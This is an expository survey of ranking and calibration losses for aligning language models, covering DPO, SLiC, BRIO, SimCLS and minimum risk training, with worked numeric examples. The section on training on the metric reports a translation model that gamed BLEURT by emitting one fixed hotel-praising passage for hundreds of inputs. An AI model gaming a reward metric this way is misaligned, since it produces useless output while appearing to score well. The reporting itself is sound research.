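# Ranking and calibration losses for preference alignment, from SLiC and RRHF to listwise methods

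## Background: scoring and ranking a model's responses

Ranking and calibration losses are training objectives for language models. A developer collects several responses to the same prompt, has people or another model judge their quality, and adjusts the language model so that the probabilities it gives those responses follow the order of the judgments more closely. Researchers first used these losses for translation and summarization, where similarity to a reference text could serve as a proxy for quality. In 2023 they began applying them to human preferences, as a simpler alternative to the reinforcement learning that developers were using to make chatbots helpful and harmless. "Calibration" here means giving better responses higher likelihood, whereas it more commonly means matching a model's stated confidence to how often it is right.

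### The probability of a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At every step it gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary, depending on the prompt and on what it has already written. The probability of a whole response is the product of these step probabilities, as Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, write it for a response y to a prompt x:

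$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The symbol π stands for the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained. The product of a response's token probabilities soon becomes too small to handle, so practitioners add their logarithms instead, which gives the sequence log-likelihood. A fifty-token response whose tokens each have a probability of about one third has a log-likelihood of about −55, or a probability of roughly one in 10²⁴. A ten-token response whose tokens each have a probability of only 22 percent has a log-likelihood of about −15, so it is far more probable as a whole. Long responses therefore get low log-likelihoods even when they are good. One remedy is length normalization, which divides the log-likelihood by the number of tokens. *RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) scores responses this way.

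A model can score any text this way, including a response that it would never have written itself, such as one by a person or another system. All the losses described below depend on this.

### From examples to preferences

A pretrained model mostly just continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that continues the question "What is the capital of France?" with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model to raise the log-likelihood of suitable responses to example prompts. The resulting SFT model is the usual starting point for preference alignment.

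Preference data add information about what a model should avoid writing, which fine-tuning on examples lacks. In the simplest form, a labeler reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. The prompt and the two labeled responses make a preference pair. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Labelers can also rank more than two responses at once. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became the standard, they ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

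Human judgments are expensive, so developers usually train a reward model on them. This is a second network, often a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a quality score. The most direct way to use it is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model generates n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model's weights unchanged but requires n generations for every answer, and Yuan and colleagues wanted to do the selection during training instead.

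### Why not reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely. Ordinary gradient descent cannot maximize the score directly, because gradients do not pass through the policy's discrete token choices. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each update small and estimates how much better a response did than expected.

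According to Yuan and colleagues, a standard PPO implementation holds four models in memory at once: the policy, the reward model, a frozen reference model for measuring how far the policy has drifted, and a value model that estimates the expected reward. The policy also has to generate new text throughout training, and the method has many settings to tune. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) add in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* that the memory demand limits the size of the model a team can train. A loss on likelihoods avoids most of these demands. With a stored set of judged responses, training needs only the policy and, for some losses, the reference model, and it runs much like supervised fine-tuning.

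Part of that 2023 argument has since weakened. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method from DeepSeek, needs no value model because it compares each response's reward with the average for several responses to the same prompt. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert writes that methods based on reinforcement learning continue to outperform simpler ones, though he finds the advantage hard to quantify. The savings are a good reason to try a likelihood loss, but they aren't evidence that it produces a better model.

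### The objective behind DPO

RLHF does not maximize reward alone. It subtracts a penalty for distance from the reference model, usually the frozen SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of moving away. The penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer. This objective has an exact solution:

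$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Under the optimal policy, the probability of each response is its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by Z(x), which makes the probabilities add up to one. When β is near zero, almost all the probability goes to the response with the highest reward, and when β is very large, the policy stays close to the reference. In practice nobody can compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible response.

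Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, gets around the sum with the help of the Bradley–Terry model. This is the assumption that the chance of preferring one response to another is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two rewards counts. If one solves the formula for the optimum for r, the result is β log(π*/π_ref) plus a term containing Z(x), and that term is the same for both responses and drops out of the difference. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, what remains is

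$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

averaged over the preference pairs. Each of the two terms inside the brackets is an implicit reward: β times the amount by which the policy has raised a response's log-likelihood above the reference. DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training, and, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) puts it, the KL constraint is present only implicitly, through the reference model.

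### Learning to rank

The field of learning to rank grew around an earlier problem in web search. Given a query and a set of documents that people have labeled for relevance, a search engine must learn scores that place the relevant documents on top. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) applies this framework to alignment by treating the prompt as the query, the responses as the documents, and the implicit reward as the ranking score. Unlike a search engine, which only orders existing documents, a language model has to write its answer, so a policy can order a fixed list of responses perfectly and still give most of its probability to text outside the list.

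Learning-to-rank losses are grouped by how many items each takes as input. A pointwise loss compares one item's score with its label, for instance through the squared error (label − score)². A pairwise loss checks whether the better of two items has the higher score. A listwise loss uses all the candidates together, for example by turning their scores into a probability distribution and comparing it with one derived from the labels, or by using the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to full rankings.

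The three kinds of loss can also be combined. *MagicSelector* (2026), a method for choosing software tools for AI agents, trains first with a pointwise loss to obtain stable relevance scores, then with a listwise loss because retrieval quality depends on the order of the candidates. *ModelLens* (2026), which ranks AI models by their expected performance on a dataset, adds together one loss of each kind and uses the pointwise one to learn absolute performance levels, which a ranking does not contain. Alignment research also continues to borrow from web search. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) aligns a model across several languages with a loss that weights pairs by their effect on a search metric.

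Two pairwise losses recur throughout the alignment literature. Write d for the lead of the better response, its score minus the score of the worse one. Then

$$\text{logistic: } \log(1 + e^{-d}) \qquad\qquad \text{hinge: } \max(0,\; 1 - d)$$

The hinge loss falls linearly until the lead equals the margin, here 1, after which the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects training. The logistic loss flattens as the lead grows but never reaches zero, so even a pair with a large lead still has a small effect. On badly misordered pairs, both losses rise by about one for each further unit of error. Liu, Qin and colleagues trace the hinge version to RankSVM, a 2002 method for ranking search results, and the logistic version to ranking work from 2005. When the scores are implicit rewards, the logistic loss on one pair equals the DPO loss.

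### Four responses, three orders

An invented example shows how much the choice of score matters. A prompt has four responses, A to D, each with a quality label between 0 and 1. The policy is partway through training, and β is 0.1.

| Response | Label | Tokens | Policy log-likelihood | Reference log-likelihood | Length-normalized score | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 50 | −55 | −60 | −1.1 | 0.5 |
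| B | 0.60 | 20 | −20 | −30 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.55 | 25 | −30 | −38 | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.10 | 10 | −15 | −10 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The labels give the order A, B, C, D. Raw log-likelihood gives D, B, C, A, ranking the worst response first because it is the shortest and the best last because it is the longest. Length normalization gives B, A, C, D, which is correct except that B narrowly beats A. The implicit reward gives B, C, A, D because training has raised B by 10 over its reference value, C by 8, and A by 5. None of the three orders matches the labels, and the errors a loss would correct depend on which score it uses.

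Whether the raw order is a fault depends on the goal of training. If we treat the labels as rewards, the formula for the KL-regularized optimum adds each reward divided by β to the reference log-likelihood. These additions are 9, 6, 5.5 and 1, which give −51 for A, −24 for B, −32.5 for C and −9 for D, before a normalizing constant that shifts all four equally. The order is still D, B, C, A. A policy that solved the RLHF objective perfectly would still give the bad short reply more probability than the good long one, because the gap between them in the reference model is so large. A loss that enforces the right order in raw likelihood therefore trains toward a different final model than DPO does.

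The DPO loss for A over D is easy to work out. A leads by 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0, and log(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.313. The hinge loss with margin 1 would be exactly zero here. Four responses make six pairs:

| Pair, better first | Gap in labels | Lead in implicit reward | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.30 | −0.5 | 0.974 |
| A over C | 0.35 | −0.3 | 0.854 |
| A over D | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| B over C | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.598 |
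| B over D | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.201 |
| C over D | 0.45 | 1.3 | 0.241 |

The losses add up to 3.18. At the start of training, when the policy and reference are identical, every lead is zero and the sum is 6 × 0.693 = 4.16, so the policy has made some progress. More than half of the current sum comes from the two pairs in which A trails.

Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's gradient update raises the log-likelihood of the better response and lowers that of the worse one, with a weight that grows as the worse response's implicit reward rises relative to the better one's. Summed over the six pairs, and leaving out the common factor β, the net weights are +1.47 on A, +0.01 on B, −0.81 on C and −0.67 on D. The update pushes the mediocre response C down harder than the bad response D because D already ranks last, while C wrongly ranks above A and is too close to B.

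The loss does not constrain the absolute level of these likelihoods. If the log-likelihoods of A and D both fell by 20, A would still lead D by 1.0 and the loss for that pair would still be 0.313, but the policy would be far less likely to write the good response.

### Where the later losses differ

The losses proposed since 2022 differ mainly in how they score a response, what unit they compare, how they use label values, and where the candidate responses come from.

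The score can be any of the three in the example. Raw and length-normalized likelihoods require only the policy in memory. The implicit reward also requires reference log-likelihoods, but it ties the loss to the KL-regularized objective.

A loss can apply to one response, a pair, or the whole list. With K candidates, a developer can train on a single pair, on all K(K−1)/2 pairs, or with a listwise loss, where how the loss treats each response depends on how the others rank.

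DPO uses only which response in a pair is better, not the label values, so in the example the pair B over C, with labels 0.05 apart, contributes nearly twice as much loss as A over D, with labels 0.80 apart. If the labels come from a noisy reward model, a gap of 0.05 may be meaningless, in which case the policy learns an arbitrary order. Losses that use the size of the gap can give such pairs less weight, but they assume that the label values carry information beyond their order.

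Yuan and colleagues accept candidate responses from any source, including stronger models and human writers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues compare three sources: an existing preference dataset of mixed origin, samples from the SFT model, and samples chosen to resemble what the optimal policy would write. They favor the last on statistical grounds, because they want to estimate the optimal policy. All three are offline, meaning that the set of responses stays fixed while the policy changes. In on-policy training, the current policy writes the responses it learns from. This keeps the comparisons relevant to its current mistakes but requires much of the generation that made PPO compute-intensive.

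## Ranking candidates in translation and summarization, up to 2022

Translation and summarization datasets usually pair each input with a single target text written by a person. Standard training, or maximum-likelihood estimation (MLE), raises the log-likelihood of that target but does not compare the other possible outputs, such as an accurate summary and a garbled one that both differ from the target. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *BRIO* that a model with zero MLE loss would give both of those summaries zero probability. In practice, models do learn to assign some outputs higher probability than others, but only by generalizing from targets for other inputs.

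Liu and colleagues measured how well a model learns to rank summaries this way. They used BART, a 2020 model with about 400 million parameters, to generate summaries of news articles, and selected a good and a bad one for each article by ROUGE score. ROUGE metrics count overlap with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. The good summaries averaged 54.0 in ROUGE-1 and the bad ones 33.5, a very wide gap, yet BART gave the better summary the higher probability only 54.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

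The weakness also appears when developers search harder for probable outputs. Beam search builds several outputs in parallel, keeping a fixed number of the most probable beginnings at each step. BART's ROUGE-1 score fell from 44.29 with 4 beams to 42.79 with 100, although a wider beam considers more candidates and should help if probability tracks quality. *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022), which introduced SLiC, traces the need for two common decoding fixes, length normalization and repetition blocking, to the same cause. Repetition blocking stops the model from repeating phrases to which it gives too much probability.

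A related problem is exposure bias. During training, the model predicts each target token from the correct preceding tokens. When it generates text, it continues from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes, which it was never trained to recover from. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, add that MLE measures errors word by word, whereas translation metrics score the whole sentence. Training on complete outputs generated by the model addresses both problems.

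### Tuning as ranking

Machine translation used ranking before neural networks became the dominant approach. Statistical translation systems scored each candidate translation with a weighted sum of numerical features. Developers usually set the weights with minimum error rate training (MERT), which searched for weights that ranked a good translation first. MERT ignored the order of the remaining candidates and could not handle more than a few dozen features.

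Hopkins and May (2011), in *Tuning as Ranking*, treated tuning a translation system as classifying pairs of candidate translations. In their example, the French "il ne va pas" has the candidates "he goes not", with features (2, 4), and "she not go", with features (6, 1). The first is better, so the weights should give a positive score to the difference between the two feature lists, (−4, 3). Weights of (−2, 1) work, since (−2)(−4) + (1)(3) = 11. An ordinary binary classifier can learn the weights from many such differences.

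Hopkins and May sampled 5,000 pairs per sentence, discarded those with a quality gap below 0.05, and kept the 50 with the widest gaps. They wanted the system to prefer good translations to bad ones, not to make fine distinctions. In tests on three language pairs, their method matched MERT and a more complex competitor, and it also worked with thousands of features, where MERT failed. They called it pairwise ranking optimization (PRO), which is unrelated to the 2023 alignment method with the same acronym.

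### Minimum risk training and its relatives

In a neural system the score is the probability of the output, and training can change all the parameters behind it. Minimum risk training, which Shen and colleagues brought to such systems, lowers the expected cost of what the model writes. For one input x with reference y*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{risk}} = \sum_{y \in S} Q(y \mid x)\,\Delta(y, y^*), \qquad Q(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^a}{\sum_{y' \in S} \pi(y' \mid x)^a}$$

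S is a set of sampled outputs, about 100 in the experiments, and Δ measures how bad each output is, for example by negative BLEU. BLEU is the usual measure of overlap between a translation and its reference. The exponent a sets how sharply the weights Q favor the most probable outputs. Training treats each output's Δ as a fixed number, so the metric need not be differentiable.

In minimum risk training, the risk can keep falling after the model ranks the candidates correctly. In an example by Shen and colleagues with three candidates, the risk is −0.50 when the model ranks them backwards and −0.71 when it ranks them correctly. It falls further, to −0.83, when the model moves more probability to the best candidate without changing the order. A pairwise hinge loss, by contrast, would stop falling once the better candidate in each pair outscored the worse one by the margin.

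If the cost is one minus the label and the weights are based on length-normalized scores, responses A, B, C and D in the four-response example get weights of 0.27, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.18, and the risk is 0.42. The gradient raises A's score and lowers D's, each with a weight of about 0.087, and hardly affects B and C, whose costs are close to the average. With raw probabilities and a = 1, the short bad response D would get 99.3 percent of the weight, and A would be so improbable that it would receive almost no update.

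*Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2017) compared risk with four older losses on German–English translation, using 16 candidates from the model for each training sentence. It combined every sequence-level loss with the token-level baseline. In the table below, c(u) is the cost of a candidate u, p(u) is its length-normalized probability, and s(u) is its average score before the model converts scores to probabilities. The candidate with the highest BLEU is u*, and the one the model scores highest is û.

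| Loss | Formula | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level baseline | MLE with label smoothing | 32.23 |
| Sequence likelihood | $-\log p(u^*) + \log \sum_u p(u)$ | 32.68 |
| Expected risk | $\sum_u c(u)\,p(u) / \sum_{u'} p(u')$ | 32.84 |
| Max-margin | $\max[0,\; c(\hat u) - c(u^*) - s(u^*) + s(\hat u)]$ | 32.55 |
| Multi-margin | $\sum_u \max[0,\; c(u) - c(u^*) - s(u^*) + s(u)]$ | 32.59 |
| Softmax-margin | $-\log p(u^*) + \log \sum_u \exp[s(u) + c(u)]$ | 32.71 |

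The baseline uses label smoothing, which reserves a little probability for tokens other than the target. All five sequence-level losses beat it, by 0.32 to 0.61 points. The best and worst of the five differ by only 0.29 points, so the choice among them mattered less than using one at all.

Their other experiments matter more for later work. With five candidates per sentence, training on risk alone reached 32.45 BLEU, and adding the ordinary token-level loss raised this to 32.85. Generating the candidates only once, before training, increased training throughput 26-fold but lowered the score to 32.44, keeping only about a third of the gain over the baseline. Fixed candidates become less useful because the model may learn to tell them apart after a single update.

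Edunov and colleagues also left the human reference out of the candidate set, whereas Shen and colleagues had included it. With the reference in the set, the model could satisfy the loss by giving almost everything a low probability and the reference a slightly higher one, which ruined the model's own outputs. The DPO loss can be satisfied in the same way.

### A separate scorer

Another approach leaves the generator unchanged and trains a second model to choose among its outputs. *SimCLS* (Liu and Liu, 2021) does this for summarization. BART generates 16 candidates by diverse beam search, which divides the beams into groups and penalizes similarity between groups. The second model, RoBERTa, encodes the article and each candidate separately, and the cosine similarity of the two encodings is the candidate's score h. As in best-of-n sampling, the candidate with the highest score becomes the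 output.

To train the scorer, Liu and Liu sort the candidates from best to worst by ROUGE and minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \max\big(0,\; h(y_i) - h(y^*)\big) + \sum_i \sum_{j>i} \max\big(0,\; h(y_j) - h(y_i) + (j-i)\lambda\big)$$

The first sum penalizes any candidate that scores higher than the reference y*. The second penalizes any pair in which the better candidate does not outscore the worse one by a margin that grows with their difference in rank, with λ set to 0.01. The scorer uses the reference only during training.

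On CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with bullet-point highlights as summaries, SimCLS raised ROUGE-1 from BART's 44.39 to 46.67. Always choosing the best of the 16 candidates would have given 54.36, and always choosing the worst would have given 33.17. BART could therefore already write much better summaries than the ones it ranked first, and the scorer recovered about 23 percent of the possible gain. On XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, the gain was only 0.5 points, which Liu and Liu attribute to less variety among such short candidates. Running SimCLS takes as much compute as best-of-n sampling.

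### BRIO: the generator as scorer

BRIO drops the second network and uses the generator's own likelihood as the score. For a candidate y with |y| tokens,

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|y|^{\alpha}} \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

With α = 1 this is the length-normalized score; other values correct for length more weakly or more strongly. After sorting the candidates by ROUGE, with y₁ the best, the ranking loss is

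$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ctr}} = \sum_i \sum_{j>i} \max\big(0,\; f(y_j) - f(y_i) + (j-i)\lambda\big)$$

and the full loss adds the ordinary cross-entropy on the reference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BRIO}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ctr}}$$

With the growing margin, which RRHF dropped in 2023, the loss is zero exactly when every candidate scores at least λ above the next one. These leads add up, so a candidate two places higher is automatically at least 2λ ahead, and the larger margins for distant pairs add no further requirement. The margin losses that Edunov and colleagues tested only compare candidates with the best one, so they can reach zero while the rest are in the wrong order.

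The cross-entropy term, which also uses label smoothing, preserves the model's ability to generate text. When it was trained on the ranking loss alone, BRIO could still score candidates but could no longer generate usable text. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 rose from 45.08 with γ = 0.1 to 47.78 with γ = 100, then fell to 46.83 with γ = 1,000.

On the four-response example, with α = 1 and λ = 0.1, the ranking loss works out as follows:

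| Pair, better first | Lead in score | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| A over C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| A over D | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B over C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B over D | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| C over D | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

The sum is 0.30. A already scores above C, but its lead is too small for a gap of two ranks. The update raises A's score with a weight of 2 and lowers B's and C's with a weight of 1 each. D gets no update from this loss because it is already far enough behind, whereas DPO and minimum risk training both push its score down.

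These numbers depend heavily on α, which Liu and colleagues copied from each base model's beam search settings. They used α = 0.6 and λ = 0.1 on XSum, and α = 2.0 and λ = 0.001 on CNN/DailyMail. With the XSum settings, A has the lowest score of the four candidates in the example, and the loss is 5.63, spread over four pairs. With the CNN/DailyMail settings, A has the highest score, and the loss is only 0.003, all from C narrowly outscoring B. The same policy with the same labels can thus appear to rank candidates badly or almost perfectly, depending on a length correction unrelated to quality.

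For each training article, the base model, either BART or PEGASUS (a summarization model with about 568 million parameters), generated 16 candidates by diverse beam search. Liu and colleagues tested BRIO both as a scorer that selects from the base model's candidates and as a generator that writes the summary itself.

| Dataset | Training articles | Base model | Base ROUGE-1 | BRIO as scorer | BRIO as generator |
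|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 287,000 | BART | 44.29 | 47.28 | 47.78 |
| XSum | 203,000 | PEGASUS | 47.46 | 48.13 | 49.07 |
| New York Times | 44,000 | BART | 55.78 | 55.98 | 57.75 |

BRIO did better on all three datasets as a generator, which needs no reranking step. Another round of training on candidates from the trained model raised the CNN/DailyMail score to 48.01. The gain is small but fits the earlier finding that fresh candidates help.

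Liu and colleagues also checked whether likelihood had become a better guide to quality. For each article, they computed the rank correlation between the model's scores for 16 candidates and the candidates' ROUGE-1 scores, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. On each model's own candidates, the average correlation was 0.047 for BART and 0.184 for BRIO. On candidates from PEGASUS, which neither model had generated, it was 0.121 for BART and 0.277 for BRIO. BRIO's correlations were much higher than BART's but still weak. The improvement was enough to reverse the beam search problem, so that increasing the number of beams from 4 to 100 now raised ROUGE-1 from 47.78 to 48.23.

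BRIO also improved calibration in the more common sense, although its loss doesn't target this. On CNN/DailyMail, the average gap between the model's confidence in its tokens and their accuracy fell from 0.41 to 0.27.

### Contrasting representations

BRIO calls its ranking loss contrastive, but other researchers at the time used the word differently. *ConVerSum* (2024) describes the approach that the image-recognition method SimCLR made popular, in which training pulls the internal representations of similar items together and pushes those of dissimilar items apart. Most contrastive work on text generation followed this pattern, often using corrupted references as negative examples. Such a loss changes how the model encodes texts and affects the order of their likelihoods only indirectly.

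Liu and colleagues compared BRIO with two contrastive summarizers built on BART. On CNN/DailyMail, BRIO reached a ROUGE-1 of 47.78, well above the reported scores of 45.02 for SeqCo and 44.53 for ConSum. ConSum, however, contrasts generated texts rather than representations, using a margin loss that separates the reference from other texts. The comparison therefore supports ranking the model's own candidates, but it can't isolate the effect of applying the loss to likelihoods.

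### Training on the metric

BRIO ranks candidates by ROUGE, and its main results are also ROUGE scores. A model could raise its score without writing better summaries. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) documents a similar problem in translation, using minimum risk training to optimize several metrics in turn. Training an English–German model on BLEURT, a neural metric, raised its BLEURT score by 15 percent, but its BLEU score fell to zero. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, the model wrote the same passage praising a hotel's location and staff. That passage scored 0.87 on BLEURT even when the reference was "123".

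Nothing so drastic happened to BRIO. Liu and colleagues trained a second version on rankings by BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning instead of exact words. It reached 47.53 ROUGE-1, almost as high as the version trained on ROUGE, and each version also beat BART on the metric it had not trained on. BRIO's cross-entropy term probably helps, since Yan and colleagues found that token-level constraints made training on a metric more robust. The test summaries also show a small sign of real improvement. Some CNN/DailyMail references contain the phrase "click here", left over from web links, which BART copied into 96 summaries and BRIO into none.

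But ROUGE and BERTScore compare a summary with the same reference, so agreement between them can't reveal a bad reference. In *BRIDO*, Lee, Goka and Ko (2025) found this problem by using QAFactEval, which generates questions from a summary and checks the answers against the article. On one of its scales, which goes up to 5, BART's CNN/DailyMail summaries scored 4.55, BRIO's 4.07 and the human references only 3.46. The references are highlights that editors wrote to accompany the article, and they often contain facts the article lacks. BRIO apparently learned to add unsupported content by learning to resemble them. Part of the difference may come from the metric, which favors summaries that copy from the source, as BART's tend to. G-Eval, which uses GPT-4 to rate summaries, scored BRIO slightly higher than BART on consistency with the article.

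BRIDO keeps BRIO's loss but ranks the N candidates mainly by how much they agree with each other:

$$\mathrm{score}(y_i) = \frac{1}{N-1+w}\Big(\sum_{j \neq i} R(y_i, y_j) + w\,R(y_i, y^*)\Big)$$

R is the ROUGE overlap of two texts, and w is the weight of the reference. Lee and colleagues reason that candidates tend to repeat facts the article supports, while invented details differ between candidates. They also make the margin proportional to the difference in score rather than in rank, so candidates with nearly equal scores need only a tiny margin between them.

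With 32 candidates, G-Eval consistency was highest at w = 31, which gives the reference as much weight as all the other candidates together. Consistency rose from BRIO's 3.68 to 3.91 on XSum and from 4.45 to 4.62 on CNN/DailyMail, on a five-point scale, while ROUGE-1 fell by a little over one point on both datasets. On CNN/DailyMail, however, the QAFactEval score was highest with the reference left out, at 4.42 with w = 0 compared with 4.22 with w = 31. Lee and colleagues ran no human evaluation that could settle the disagreement between the two metrics. If the base model makes the same mistake in most of its candidates, ranking by agreement also places the summaries that repeat it highest.

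## Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), 2022

In October 2022, Zhao and colleagues at Google Research proposed sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) as a third stage of training after pretraining and fine-tuning. The method is related to BRIO but takes its quality labels from the model's own internal representations instead of ROUGE. They applied it to summarization, question answering, question generation and turning structured data into sentences.

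### The procedure

SLiC has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model in the ordinary way on pairs of an input x and a reference text y*.
2. Generate m candidates with the fine-tuned model for every input in the same training set. Most of the experiments used 15.
3. Compute a similarity s between each candidate and the reference.
4. Continue training from the fine-tuned weights on a calibration loss, which compares the candidates' likelihoods, plus a regularizer, which keeps the model close to its fine-tuned state:

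$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cal}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}$$

The model generates its candidates only once. Edunov and colleagues had found fixed candidates less effective in translation, but Zhao and colleagues chose them to avoid generating text throughout training.

### Similarity in the decoder's hidden states

Zhao and colleagues used PEGASUS, an encoder-decoder model, in which an encoder reads the whole input and a decoder then writes the output. For each output token the decoder computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that depends on the input and on the output so far. With ê for the hidden states of a candidate and e* for those of the reference, the similarity is

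$$s(\hat y, y^*; x) = \sum_{n \in \{1,2,4,8\}} F_n, \qquad F_n = \frac{2 P_n R_n}{P_n + R_n}$$

$$P_n = \frac{1}{|\hat e|} \sum_i \max_j\; \hat e_{i:i+n}^{\top} e^*_{j:j+n}, \qquad R_n = \frac{1}{|e^*|} \sum_j \max_i\; \hat e_{i:i+n}^{\top} e^*_{j:j+n}$$

The products are cosine similarities between spans of n tokens. P_n averages each candidate span's highest similarity to any reference span, so it falls when the candidate contains material that the reference lacks. R_n averages each reference span's highest similarity to any candidate span, so it falls when the candidate omits material from the reference. BERTScore has the same structure but uses a separate encoder and compares only single tokens.

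Ranking by hidden states adds very little computation and needs no extra model. Hidden states also depend on the input, whereas ROUGE only compares two texts. Because the evaluation would use ROUGE, ranking by something else reduced the risk that the model would learn the metric's quirks.

### Four losses and two regularizers

In the conference version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues say they chose their four calibration losses to find out whether the size of a difference in similarity matters and whether comparing a whole list works better than comparing pairs. In the table, ŷ₊ and ŷ₋ are two randomly chosen candidates, and ŷ₊ is the one more similar to the reference. In the list losses, candidate 1 is the most similar. The constant β sets the margin and is unrelated to the β in DPO.

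| Loss | Compares | Uses similarity values | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | a pair | no | $\max(0,\; \beta - \log \pi(\hat y_+) + \log \pi(\hat y_-))$ |
| Margin | a pair | yes | $\max(0,\; \beta(s_+ - s_-) - \log \pi(\hat y_+) + \log \pi(\hat y_-))$ |
| List rank | the list | no | $\sum_{i<j} \max(0,\; \beta(j-i) - \log \pi(\hat y_i) + \log \pi(\hat y_j))$ |
| Expected reward | the list | yes | $-\sum_i s_i\, \pi(\hat y_i) / \sum_j \pi(\hat y_j)$ |

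List rank is BRIO's ranking loss without the length correction. Expected reward is minimum risk training with similarity in place of a negative cost.

The two regularizers both work token by token along the reference text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ce}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{kl}} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y^*_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ft}}(\cdot \mid x, y^*_{<t})\big)$$

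The cross-entropy regularizer continues the fine-tuning objective, as in BRIO. The KL regularizer penalizes distance from the frozen fine-tuned model π_ft. SLiC measures this distance only after prefixes of the reference, so the penalty doesn't directly limit how far the model moves from π_ft on other texts. The KL penalty in RLHF is instead measured on responses sampled from the policy.

### How length enters the rank loss

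The rank loss uses raw log-likelihoods, which fall with every added token. With β = 1, the four-response example gives these values:

| Pair, better first | Lead in raw log-likelihood | Rank loss |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | −35 | 36 |
| A over C | −25 | 26 |
| A over D | −40 | 41 |
| B over C | 10 | 0 |
| B over D | −5 | 6 |
| C over D | −15 | 16 |

The sum is 125, whereas BRIO's loss on length-normalized scores was 0.30, with no contribution from the pair A over D. Here that pair adds 41, entirely because of A's length. A's tokens have an average probability of about 33 percent, compared with about 22 percent for D's, but A has 50 tokens and its log-likelihood is 40 below D's. If A had ten tokens with the same average, its log-likelihood would be −11, which is 4 above D's, and the pair's loss would be zero.

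Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in A and lowers that of every token in D by the same amount. The loss on the pair reaches zero when this change is 0.68 per token, which brings the average token probability to 66 percent in A and 11 percent in D. The policy has to assign much higher probability to the exact wording of a long, good response just to rank it above a short, bad one. When the shorter response is the better one, the loss is too small. If A and D exchanged labels, D would already lead by 40 and the loss would be zero, even though D's tokens are less probable on average.

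Summed over the six pairs, the gradient raises A and lowers D, each with a weight of 3, while its effects on B and C cancel out. A hinge gives every unsatisfied pair the same weight, whether its loss is 6 or 41. The margin also hardly matters at this scale. With β = 10, the value in Zhao and colleagues' final recipe, the loss for A over D is 50 instead of 41. The margin loss with β = 1 is 40.8, so the large gap between the two labels has almost no influence compared with the difference in length.

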